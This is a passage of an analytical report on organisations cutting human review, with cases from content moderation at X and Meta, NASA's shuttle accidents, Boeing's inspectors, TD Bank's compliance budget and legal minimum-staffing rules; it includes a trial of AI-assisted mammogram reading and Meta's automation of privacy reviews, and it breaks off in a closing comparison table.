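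With X's reported staff, the system prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across six languages. It made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. These staff counts date from after the first cuts, but X had lost only about an eighth of its front-line moderators by then, so the staff from before the cuts would probably not have done much better.

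Twitter would have had to spend about 1.3% of its 2021 revenue, or $66 million a year, to prevent 80% of the exposure to hateful tweets in English. The cost is low because attention is uneven. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% got 80% of the total. Reviewing enough tweets to find 80% of all hateful English ones, popular or not, would have cost 8.2% of revenue.

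The estimate depends heavily on how carefully people work:

| To prevent 80% of exposure | Moderator positions, all eight languages | Cost, all eight languages | Cost, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | 21,665 | 7.9% of revenue | 1.3% of revenue |
| One reviewer per tweet, 100 an hour | 7,222 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| One reviewer per tweet, 200 an hour | 3,611 | 1.3% | 0.2% |

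Tonneau and colleagues call their main estimate, in the first row, an upper bound because platforms rarely have three people check a post. Other assumptions make it too low. The estimate covers wages, at $20 an hour in English and less in most other languages, but leaves out managers, training and software. The simulation assumes moderators catch all the hate they review, but the study's trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately. It also removes each tweet soon after posting, before most people see it, whereas a real queue takes hours. The estimate uses only text from a single day, so it may not apply to video.

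### Is the fine big enough?

Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, nearly eight times the estimated cost of moderation in English. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the maximum fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice. The estimated cost for all eight languages is slightly below the British maximum and above the DSA's 6% maximum, but neither law covers most Arabic or Turkish tweets.

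Comparing the spending with the maximum fine overstates how much the law deters companies, because it ignores how likely the fine is. Spending 1.3% of revenue a year to avoid a 10% fine makes sense only if it lowers the yearly chance of that fine by at least 13 percentage points. Regulators have given companies little reason to think the chance is that high. The European Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules, and its inquiry into X's handling of illegal content was still open when the study appeared.

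Germany had already tried such a law, the Network Enforcement Act, which required platforms to remove illegal content, including hate speech, and allowed fines of up to €50 million. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in German would have cost an estimated $21 million or so a year. Yet Twitter had removed only 16% of those tweets, no more than in languages without such a law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this may be because German fines had punished poor reporting and procedures rather than failure to remove content.

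### Meta changes its aims

A platform can also remove less content by choice. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and allow more speech on subjects such as immigration and gender. Its software would stop searching for minor violations and concentrate on illegal and serious ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta would act on minor violations only after a user reported them. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes, and in some cases it would require several reviewers to agree before removing a post.

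By Meta's own figures, Instagram and Facebook together removed about a third fewer items in the first quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. Meta had announced in advance that it would remove less, so the drop is not evidence of staff cuts, although a similar drop at X would look like the result of them. Requiring several reviewers to agree on a removal also means that the same staff will remove fewer posts.

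Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States over the same period. It also reported a slight rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Those posts still broke the new rules, so the looser enforcement probably did some harm, though only a little by these figures. Meta chose the measures and did the counting. Some posts that it would once have counted as hateful no longer count under the new rules, so its hate speech figures from before and after the change are hard to compare.

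### What X's advertisers did

Advertisers can punish a platform faster than regulators can. In July 2023, Musk said that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. It was about $4.5 billion in 2021, so the loss was probably over $2 billion a year.

People disagree about why the advertisers left. Musk blamed activists, and in September 2023 he singled out the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, for pressuring companies. In 2024, X sued an advertising industry group, accusing it of organising an illegal boycott. Critics of X said companies simply didn't want their advertisements next to hate speech. The advertising market was also weak in late 2022. Several large companies, including Apple and Disney, stopped advertising in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. More moderators wouldn't have helped in that case, because they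 couldn't realistically have deleted the owner's posts.

If weak moderation caused even a tenth of X's lost revenue, it was costing the company more than $200 million a year, over three times the estimated cost of preventing most exposure to hate in English. X might then have saved money by hiring moderators. But nobody has shown how much of the loss weak moderation caused, and an owner who believes that activists caused all of it has no reason to hire more moderators.

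## Accident and criminal investigations: quality-assurance cuts in spaceflight, aircraft and banking

Researchers studying Twitter had to infer the effects of weaker review from samples of posts, because outsiders couldn't see how the company made decisions. After a fatal accident or a serious crime, investigators can question managers and read their memos. American investigators have done this at NASA, Boeing and TD Bank, which had all cut back on checking or underfunded it.

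### NASA before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. To prevent such accidents, NASA employed safety staff to look for hazards, reliability engineers to work out what would happen if each part failed, and quality-assurance staff to oversee inspections and problem reports.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony in which no witness mentioned NASA's safety and quality-assurance staff. It called its chapter on these staff "The Silent Safety Program". The night before the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the maker of the booster rockets, whose engineers were worried about the cold. Nobody thought to invite anyone from safety or quality assurance.

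At NASA headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20 for safety, reliability and quality assurance across the agency. One spent 25% of his time on the shuttle and another spent 10%, together about a third of a full-time job. The Commission found that NASA had cut safety, reliability and quality assurance staff at headquarters and at Marshall while shuttle flights were becoming more frequent, but its chapter doesn't give staff numbers from before and after the cuts. A separate panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 and no longer existed by 1981.

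The apparent reason was that NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and expected routine flights to need less checking. Safety managers sometimes agreed. In 1983 the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle programme, submitted a change that ended most reporting of problems from the other centres to the programme's managers. He later said the old requirements had not been productive for the operational phase. The Commission disagreed, because the shuttle was still a new machine and more flights produced more anomalies to track.

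A joint failed in one of Challenger's boosters, where rubber O-rings should have kept hot gas from escaping. In the first nine shuttle flights, NASA found only one O-ring problem in joints of this type. From the tenth flight through the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half had one. A likely cause was NASA's leak test, which at a higher pressure blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. Marshall's quality director told the Commission that the trend "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data, but nobody had done so.

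The Rogers Commission concluded that the staff cuts had "seriously limited" NASA's safety work, and that the accident might not have happened if the safety programme had worked properly. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) said only that the cuts "may have limited" reviews, and mainly blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior managers. Managers at every level already had information about the joint, and a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 should have been enough to make them act.

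If the committee is right, a larger safety staff might only have issued another warning that managers ignored. The Commission's findings partly support this. Marshall's quality director reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware, so extra staff in the same structure might still have been unable to stop a launch.

### NASA after Challenger

According to NASA, it created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. This fix was incomplete from the start. After a second shuttle and its crew of seven were lost, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the head of the office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congress's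 audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

Budget pressure then made things worse. In 1996 NASA began moving shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, along with much of the responsibility for safety. Kennedy Space Center, which prepared the shuttles for launch, cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives exact figures for Marshall:

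| Inspections at Marshall | 1990 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By government inspectors | 49,000 | 13,700 | −72% |
| By contractors | 821,000 | 461,000 | −44% |

GAO reported in 2000 that NASA's whole shuttle workforce had shrunk by more than a third since 1995 and that those who remained showed signs of overwork. At Kennedy Space Center, staff asked for a final review of each main engine before installation, but managers repeatedly refused because they didn't have enough people.

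The remaining inspections seem to have become much less effective. Of 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003 that could have led to a rejection, only 20 did, or about one in 7,000. Technicians and inspectors told the board they didn't believe this rate. Kennedy's quality managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting a contractor's work and told them to help fix it instead, which left no record of the fault.

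Columbia was lost because a piece of foam broke off during launch and damaged its wing. The board thought NASA's organisation was as much to blame as the foam, and listed years of tight resources and schedule pressure among the organisational causes. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the board's finding that a "silent safety program" had returned by the eve of the accident. But the board called the faults in quality assurance "unrelated to the Columbia accident", though it feared they could contribute to a future one. The 80% cut in inspections is therefore good evidence of how far review can decline, but citing it as a cause of the accident goes beyond what the board found.

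### Boeing's inspectors

At Boeing's factories near Seattle, mechanics build the aircraft and inspectors check each job. Boeing had just over 3,000 inspectors there in early 2019. It planned to cut about 450 inspector positions that year and perhaps as many in 2020, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs*. Mechanics would check much of their own work instead. Tully (2024), in *Boeing braces for battle*, reports the machinists' union's estimate that Boeing removed 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections (22%) on each 737 Max between 2017 and 2019.

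Boeing justified the cuts by saying that better tools and simpler processes would prevent defects, so mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president behind the plan, had come from the car industry. He said that inspections were "only 87% effective" and that a second person's check added nothing once a process was stable.

The 87% figure is a strange argument for having fewer inspections. If it means that inspectors catch 87 of every 100 defects, 13 get through. Without inspectors, all 100 would get through unless the mechanics made fewer mistakes or caught more of them. The new tools would have to eliminate 87% of defects to match the inspectors.

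Boeing also had data showing 20% fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. Inspectors told a union meeting that managers had pressed them to get defects fixed without recording them, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls*. The Columbia board found the same practice at Kennedy. One inspector told The Herald that the numbers had improved only because nobody was identifying the defects. Even if inspectors recorded every defect they found, removing 22% of inspections would reduce recorded defects by about 22% if defects were spread evenly. The similarity to Boeing's 20% may be a coincidence, since the two figures cover different periods and the 20% covers several types of aircraft. But a count of the defects inspectors find can't show that inspectors are unnecessary.

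The union resisted, and in April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee examine every removal. In late 2020, committee members complained to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about ten cases. In May 2021 the FAA found that Boeing had broken its rules in all ten, sometimes by giving inspection authority to production workers without the right training or certification.

The number of inspectors who lost their jobs is less clear. Gates (2024), in *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*, reports that Boeing never carried out the 900 job cuts, and Boeing says it reinstated every check it had removed under the plan. The union, IAM, says in an undated statement that restored inspections led to the recall of "many of our laid-off inspectors". Both accounts may be true if Boeing laid off those inspectors for another reason, such as the pandemic.

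On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of America's transport accident investigators, found that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that nearby rivets could be repaired. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection when they put the plug back, but nobody created one. A shorter NTSB statement, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), attributes the lack of a quality-assurance inspection to the missing record.

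In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and listed weak FAA enforcement as a contributing factor. The statement doesn't mention the plan to cut inspectors. Workers had been failing for at least ten years to follow the instruction for removing parts, so the problem was older than the plan. The NTSB also criticised how Boeing handled the loss of experienced workers. About 6,000 union members left between 2019 and 2021, by Tully's account, and Boeing hired 3,500 machinists in 2023 alone.

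Tully makes the broader claim that Boeing's problems all come from long-hidden failings in quality control. A retired machinist told Tully he had warned his bosses about cutting safeguards. By January 2024, though, Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than its peak before the pandemic. Tully's claim may be a fair judgement of Boeing's culture, but more inspectors wouldn't necessarily have found the missing bolts, because the inspection depended on a record that didn't exist. A content moderator is in a similar position when software never puts a harmful post in the queue.

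After the accident, Boeing added inspections in its own factories and sent staff to Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that made the fuselage, to check the door plug and more than 50 other points. It also let airlines send their own inspectors. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 the FAA was still limiting production of the 737 Max, approving each new aircraft itself and keeping more of its own inspectors in the factories. Boeing could make more money by building more aircraft, so the production limit gave it a reason to improve its checks. The FAA raised the limit from 38 to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025.

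### TD Bank's flat budget

American banks have to look for money laundering, in which criminals move their proceeds through accounts to hide where the money came from. Software scans transactions for suspicious patterns and raises alerts. Compliance staff decide which patterns the software should look for, investigate the alerts, and report suspicious customers to the government.

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, weakened its anti-money-laundering work by limiting the budget, without needing to dismiss the staff who did it. When the bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, the US Department of Justice described a rule, which executives called the "flat cost paradigm", that budgets should not rise from one year to the next, even though the bank's profits and risks were growing. The bank spent less on American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018.

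A flat budget can amount to a deep cut. If the number of transactions grows by 8% a year, a fixed budget pays for half as much checking per transaction after nine years, and inflation makes the cut deeper. An outsider who looked only for layoffs would miss it, just as they could miss a fall in moderation coverage when the number of moderators stays steady.

The bank left whole categories of transactions out of its automated monitoring, including domestic electronic transfers between banks and most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, it failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. It also added no new patterns to the software for years, although its own staff, auditors and regulators had pointed out weaknesses.

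Prosecutors made a stronger causal claim than the Columbia or door plug investigators, saying the bank's failures had enabled three criminal networks to move more than $670 million through its accounts. One network moved over $470 million, largely by depositing cash at branches, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Some branch staff could see that something was wrong, so better software might not have been enough. Bank employees also helped another network launder money.

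The bank admitted the facts as part of its plea, which makes them more reliable than an accusation, but the two sides negotiated the wording and the facts were never tested at trial. The $670 million is only what investigators found. Most of the $18.3 trillion was presumably ordinary payments, but nobody knows how much other criminal money it included.

The penalties came to about $3.1 billion, including $1.8 billion to the Justice Department. The bank also had to accept outside monitors and a cap on the assets of its American business, which stops it from growing there. The Justice Department dated the failures from 2014 to 2023, so the fines average roughly $310 million a year. If executives had known in 2014 that they would certainly face this penalty unless they improved compliance, it would have been worth spending up to that much more each year to avoid it. If they thought the chance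 was one in ten, the figure falls to $31 million. The flat budget may therefore have looked sensible to them, at least until the investigation began. The asset cap could be the stronger deterrent, since a bank can't treat it as a one-off expense.

### Microsoft's testers

Microsoft cut back on separate software testers in 2014 without any comparable disaster. Until then, many of its teams had developers who wrote code and testers who tried to break it. In July, Satya Nadella, the new chief executive, told Bloomberg that it often made sense for developers to test their own code. Microsoft was about to cut up to 18,000 jobs, most of them in the phone business it had bought from Nokia. It didn't publish how many were testers.

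Microsoft gave part of the testers' work to users. Volunteers called Windows Insiders tried new versions of Windows early and reported faults. Microsoft then released each update to a small share of computers, watched the data they sent back and expanded the release if few things went wrong. Unlike Boeing's mechanics, Microsoft's developers had a second check on their work, although it came later.

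The arrangement failed visibly in October 2018, when a Windows update deleted some users' documents and photographs. Microsoft stopped the release within days and said that reports of lost files came from 0.01% of installations. About 700 million computers ran Windows 10, so at that rate 70,000 people would have lost files if everyone had received the update. The staged release therefore probably prevented a lot of harm.

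But some Insiders had reported the deletions before the release. Their reports attracted few votes from other users, and Microsoft, which had no reliable way to escalate serious problems, missed them among the thousands of others it received. A tester on staff who had lost a folder of documents would probably have told someone at once. Microsoft later let users mark how severe a problem was.

Michael Fortin, a Microsoft vice president, defended the wider approach that November with data showing that customers were contacting support about Windows 10 less and less. This is some evidence that the change worked. But Microsoft selected the data, and the decline could also mean that users had become familiar with Windows 10 or had given up on support. No outside study compared what the new method found with what the dismissed testers would have found.

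Staged release works best when faults appear quickly and the company can reverse the damage. If a Windows update stops printers from working, the first few thousand users can report it and Microsoft can send out a fix. The method is much less suitable for rare faults that do permanent damage. NASA couldn't have tested its boosters this way, because a failure could kill the crew.

### What disasters leave out

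Microsoft's case is unusual because most evidence about quality-assurance cuts, like the evidence for Rasmussen's model of drift, comes from organisations where something terrible happened. If a factory dismissed a third of its inspectors and then had no serious problems for ten years, nobody would appoint a commission to study it.

The missing cases make it hard to learn how dangerous cuts are. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies reduce their checking at some point in a decade, and 100 don't:

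| | If cuts are harmless | If cuts double the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without a cut | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster after a cut | 1% | 2% |
| Disasters at companies that cut | 9 | 18 |
| Disasters at other companies | 1 | 1 |
| Share of disasters that follow a cut | 90% | 95% |

In both columns, investigators would find that nearly every disaster followed a cut. Someone who read only their reports could barely tell whether the cuts were harmless or doubled the risk. Finding out would require comparing the disaster rate among all 900 companies that cut with the rate among all 100 that didn't, and no accident report contains that comparison.

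Hindsight adds to the problem, because the O-ring trend was obvious to the Rogers Commission once it knew which part had failed. Before the launch, that data was one item among many, and the House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA managers received large amounts of information with little indication of what was important. After an accident, investigators can usually find a warning that someone should have noticed, and it is natural to conclude that more staff would have noticed it.

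Investigators can also stop too early. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised inquiries that go no further than identifying the broken part and the person closest to it, because they lead organisations to replace a part or an employee and believe they have solved the problem. The Board avoided this by examining decades of budgets and management. But almost any large organisation has had budget cuts and schedule pressure, so a wider inquiry is more likely to find causes that are also present in successful organisations.

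These investigations are very good at showing how review fails. They established that nobody invited a safety engineer to the Challenger teleconference, and that nobody inspected the door plug because a form was missing. A survey of a thousand companies would be unlikely to uncover either fact. But the investigations can't show how often such failures lead to harm.

A few cuts leave a record without causing a disaster. The Columbia board documented the decline of inspections at Kennedy and Marshall only because it was already investigating something else. The FAA examined Boeing's missing inspections after the union complained in 2021, more than two years before the door plug blew out. Complaints are selective too, since workers without a union may have nobody to complain for them. But complaints allow a regulator to examine a cut while it is still possible to reverse it.

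## Legal history: minimum human staffing rules that held and that gave way

In some kinds of work, a statute, a licence or a regulator's order requires people to do the checking, so managers can't legally cut them. Some of these rules have lasted for decades. Others formally stayed in place while people did less and less of the checking, and one never took effect.

### Licensed operators in nuclear control rooms

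The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes its staffing rule into the licence of every American power reactor. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a more qualified senior operator must also be in the control room.

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a nuclear reactor's senior operator could be on call rather than at the plant. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set minimum numbers for each shift, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). A single running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators per shift. The NRC's review criteria call for enough people to fill five rotating shifts, or at least 20 licence holders.

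Even a breach of a few seconds violates the rule. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven lapses between 1992 and 1994, which together lasted about 35 minutes. The shortest lasted 5 to 10 seconds. The longest lasted 22 minutes at the Byron plant in Illinois, where a senior operator left to look at an equipment problem and the operators didn't notice that no other senior operator was in the room. In some of these cases, the NRC took action against both the plants and individual operators. Some plants added clips to security cards to remind people not to walk out.

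Other lapses may have gone unreported, and an operator can be present without paying attention. But the penalty for inattention can be severe. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and it stayed shut for about two years.

New kinds of reactor no longer have to follow the fixed numbers. Under the NRC's Part 53 rule, which took effect in April 2026 according to the American Nuclear Society, a company can propose its own minimum. It must justify the number with an analysis of what operators will need to do, and the NRC must approve it. The law firm Perkins Coie says that if a design can meet the safety criteria without anyone intervening in an accident, operators with a general licence replace individually licensed ones. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe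 operations* still requires these operators to be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are.

The NRC argues that staffing numbers designed for large water-cooled reactors may be too high or too low for other designs. This seems reasonable, but the NRC is also under political pressure to license reactors faster. *Proposed Part 57*, a draft rule for very small reactors, cites a 2025 executive order and would allow remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

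### Two pilots in an airliner

European law requires at least two pilots on large commercial aeroplanes. Manufacturers have proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, according to a study for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. They argue that existing automation makes this possible.

EASA's researchers studied single-pilot operations with surveys, workshops and flight simulators. The agency concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It listed five concerns: detecting that the lone pilot is incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and toilet breaks. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency had expected this result.

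IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, cites the study as support for keeping two pilots and argues that automation can't make up for the missing one. Its members' jobs are at stake, and its claim goes further than EASA's finding. The study failed to show that flying with one pilot in the cruise is as safe as flying with two, but it didn't show that it is dangerous. Under EASA's approach, the lack of proof that it was as safe was enough to keep the second pilot. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots first.

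This burden of proof can be met, as it was for removing the flight engineer, who used to be the third crew member on many airliners. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared.

### Nurses in California

California was the first American state to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios throughout its hospitals. The legislature passed the law in 1999, and the ratios took effect in 2004. A nurse in intensive care could have at most two patients. The limit on general medical and surgical wards was six, and it fell to five in 2005.

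Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger tried to postpone the move to five patients per nurse with an emergency regulation. The California Nurses Association sued and won, and he dropped his appeal in 2005. The ratios have survived, although the state let hospitals apply for temporary waivers during the pandemic. Since 2020, the state has been able to fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for later ones. If leaving out one nurse saves $1,000 a shift, even the lower fine exceeds the saving on average when the state catches more than one violation in 15.

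The evidence that patients benefited is mixed. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in three states and estimated that with California's ratios, surgical deaths would have been 13.9% lower in New Jersey and 10.6% lower in Pennsylvania. But it compared the states only after the law took effect, and California's hospitals may differ in other ways.

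Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes*, looked at changes over time. Hospitals that had been short of nurses hired more because of the law, but the study found no resulting improvement in its two measures of patient safety.

The most favourable evidence comes from Queensland, Australia, which introduced nurse-to-patient ratios in some of its public hospitals in 2016. A study in *The Lancet* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that had no ratios. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and didn't fall in the others. Overall, the evidence that ratios protect nurses' jobs is much clearer than the evidence that they save lives, though they probably do some of both.

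### Meat inspectors who watch other inspectors

A staffing rule can also keep inspectors in place while they do much less of the inspecting. American law requires government inspectors to examine the carcass of every animal slaughtered for general sale. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture tried letting slaughterhouse employees sort the carcasses while its own inspectors supervised them.

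The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against the department because its inspectors would be "inspecting people not carcasses". The department then put one inspector back on each line, after the company's sorters, and the same court accepted this arrangement in 2002. A 2014 rule allowed chicken and turkey plants across the country to use a similar system.

On the older chicken lines, each inspector examined up to 35 birds a minute, so the fastest lines, at 140 birds a minute, needed four inspectors. Under the new system, a single inspector at the end of the line may have to inspect all 140. The time for each bird then falls from 1.7 seconds to 0.4. Some plants have waivers to run at 175 birds a minute, which leaves about a third of a second for each.

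In 2019 the department let pork plants adopt a similar system with no limit on line speed. The food workers' union challenged this, and in 2021 a judge struck down the part on line speeds because the department had ignored the risk of injuries to workers. Later that year, the department let some plants apply to run faster on a trial basis. In 2025 it said it would write rules to make higher speeds permanent for both pork and poultry.

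The department defends the new system by arguing that company staff can remove visibly damaged birds, which frees inspectors to check hygiene and take samples for bacteria. That is a good reason to change what inspectors do, but the evidence for the change was weaker. In 2013 GAO found that the department hadn't properly evaluated its pilot projects before proposing to expand the poultry system.

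### The nursing-home rule that never took effect

In May 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare issued the first national minimum for total nursing care in nursing homes. Each home would have to provide 3.48 hours of care per resident per day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts a day for every 100 residents, and keep a registered nurse on site at all hours. The agency planned to phase in these requirements over a period of up to five years.

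The agency estimated that about four in five nursing homes would have needed more staff, at a total cost of $43 billion over ten years. The industry sued. In April 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the main requirements, largely because Congress had already required a registered nurse for eight hours a day and the agency had no authority to raise that to 24. A judge in Iowa ruled similarly in June. In July Congress barred enforcement until late 2034, and in December the agency repealed the requirements.

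The rule was at least as precise as California's, and unions and residents' groups supported it. But it rested on an agency's interpretation of an old statute, whereas California's legislature had voted for ratios. Its opponents also sued before any home had hired people to comply, so few nurses or families would lose something they already had if the rule was struck down.

### Testing whether a second reader is necessary

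European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. Double reading is a professional standard in Sweden, where radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace much of the second reading.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second read those that scored 10.

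Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health*:

| | Standard double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancer. The extra cancers could have included slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the main measure was cancers that appeared between screenings, after a mammogram that had seemed clear. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the result met the standard set in advance for showing that the AI group did no worse.

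The trial used one AI product in one region of Sweden, with mostly experienced radiologists. It can't show whether radiologists who train with the software will be as good at noticing its mistakes. Still, it provides much better evidence than Meta published for replacing moderators, because the researchers chose their main measure beforehand and waited two years to count what each method had missed.

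### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

EU law requires online platforms to involve people in appeals, but this duty is much vaguer than a minimum staffing rule. On Griffin and Stallman's reading of the Digital Services Act, qualified staff must supervise the complaints system but need not see each complaint. A US appeals court rejected a similar arrangement for slaughterhouses because the statute required inspection of the carcasses themselves.

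Users appealed 165 million platform decisions in the act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, but some of those reversals may have come from better software rather than human review. The European Commission also reports that outside settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. This suggests that the platforms' own appeals leave a fair number of mistakes uncorrected, even if people take only their strongest cases to an outside body.

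Having a person read every appeal might not require many staff. At one minute each, 165 million appeals would take 2.75 million hours. Over two years, at 1,600 working hours a year, that is about 860 full-time people for all platforms combined. TikTok alone reported more than four times as many moderators for the EU in early 2026. The real number would be higher, because a minute is too short for a difficult case and small languages would need spare staff. Even at five minutes per appeal, the total would be about 4,300 people.

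### Meta's privacy reviews

Meta's reviews of its own products are a clearer case of a legal duty surviving while most of the human work disappears. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta, then called Facebook, of breaking an earlier privacy order. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020 and lasts at least 20 years.

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's reviews of new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. Meta then planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. A person would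 review the project only if it involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback.

Reviewers lost power as well as work. The Information reported that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches and that product teams would have the final say on acceptable risks. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025).

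Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, audits them afterwards and has people review new or high-risk products. There is a good case for this, because the order requires a review of every modified product, however small the change, and reviewers who are busy approving minor updates have less time for a new app for children. But NPR saw documents in which Meta considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta hasn't published how many automated decisions it audits.

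The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) probably allows most of this. Before Meta launches any new or modified product that uses personal information, it must conduct a privacy review and record the decision. If the risk is material, as with products for minors or products that use health data, it must also write a detailed report. The order doesn't require a person to do the review or write the report, and it sets no number of reviewers.

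The omission matters because the same order requires Facebook to check outside app developers with measures including "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". The part about Meta's own products has no such phrase. The order also requires Meta to adjust its privacy programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods", which Meta could cite in defence of automation. The FTC could reply that the methods still have to control the risks, and that a questionnaire is a weak assessment if the answers come from the team that wants to launch the product.

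The order does require people higher up:

- Qualified employees must run the privacy programme, and only a committee of independent directors can remove them. One is the chief privacy officer for product.
- An outside assessor must examine the programme every two years without relying mainly on what managers say. Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) presented this as one of the main changes.
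- Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, must certify every quarter that the programme complies.
- Removing a director from the board for good-faith work on the privacy committee takes two-thirds of shareholder votes. Zuckerberg controls about 60%.

So the order protects the people who supervise the system but not those who review products. In 2025, Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, announced the automation. His own job was among the best protected in the company, but that didn't give him a reason to keep the reviewers.

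Enforcement is uncertain too. The FTC has proposed findings that Facebook broke the 2020 order, but those on record concern misleading statements about data sharing, which began before the reviews were automated. Meta's lawyer has also argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If Meta wins, the FTC will presumably find it harder to tighten the order and require human reviewers.

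### Which rules survived

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | Cost of breach | Main defenders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Licensed people at the controls and in the room | NRC | Enforcement against plant and operator; possible shutdown | NRC | Held for existing reactors; flexible for new designs |
| Airline pilots | At least two | Aviation authorities | Airline may not legally fly | Pilots' unions, EASA | Held |
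| California nurses | A maximum number of patients per nurse | State health department | $15,000 to $30,000 | Nurses' union | Held |
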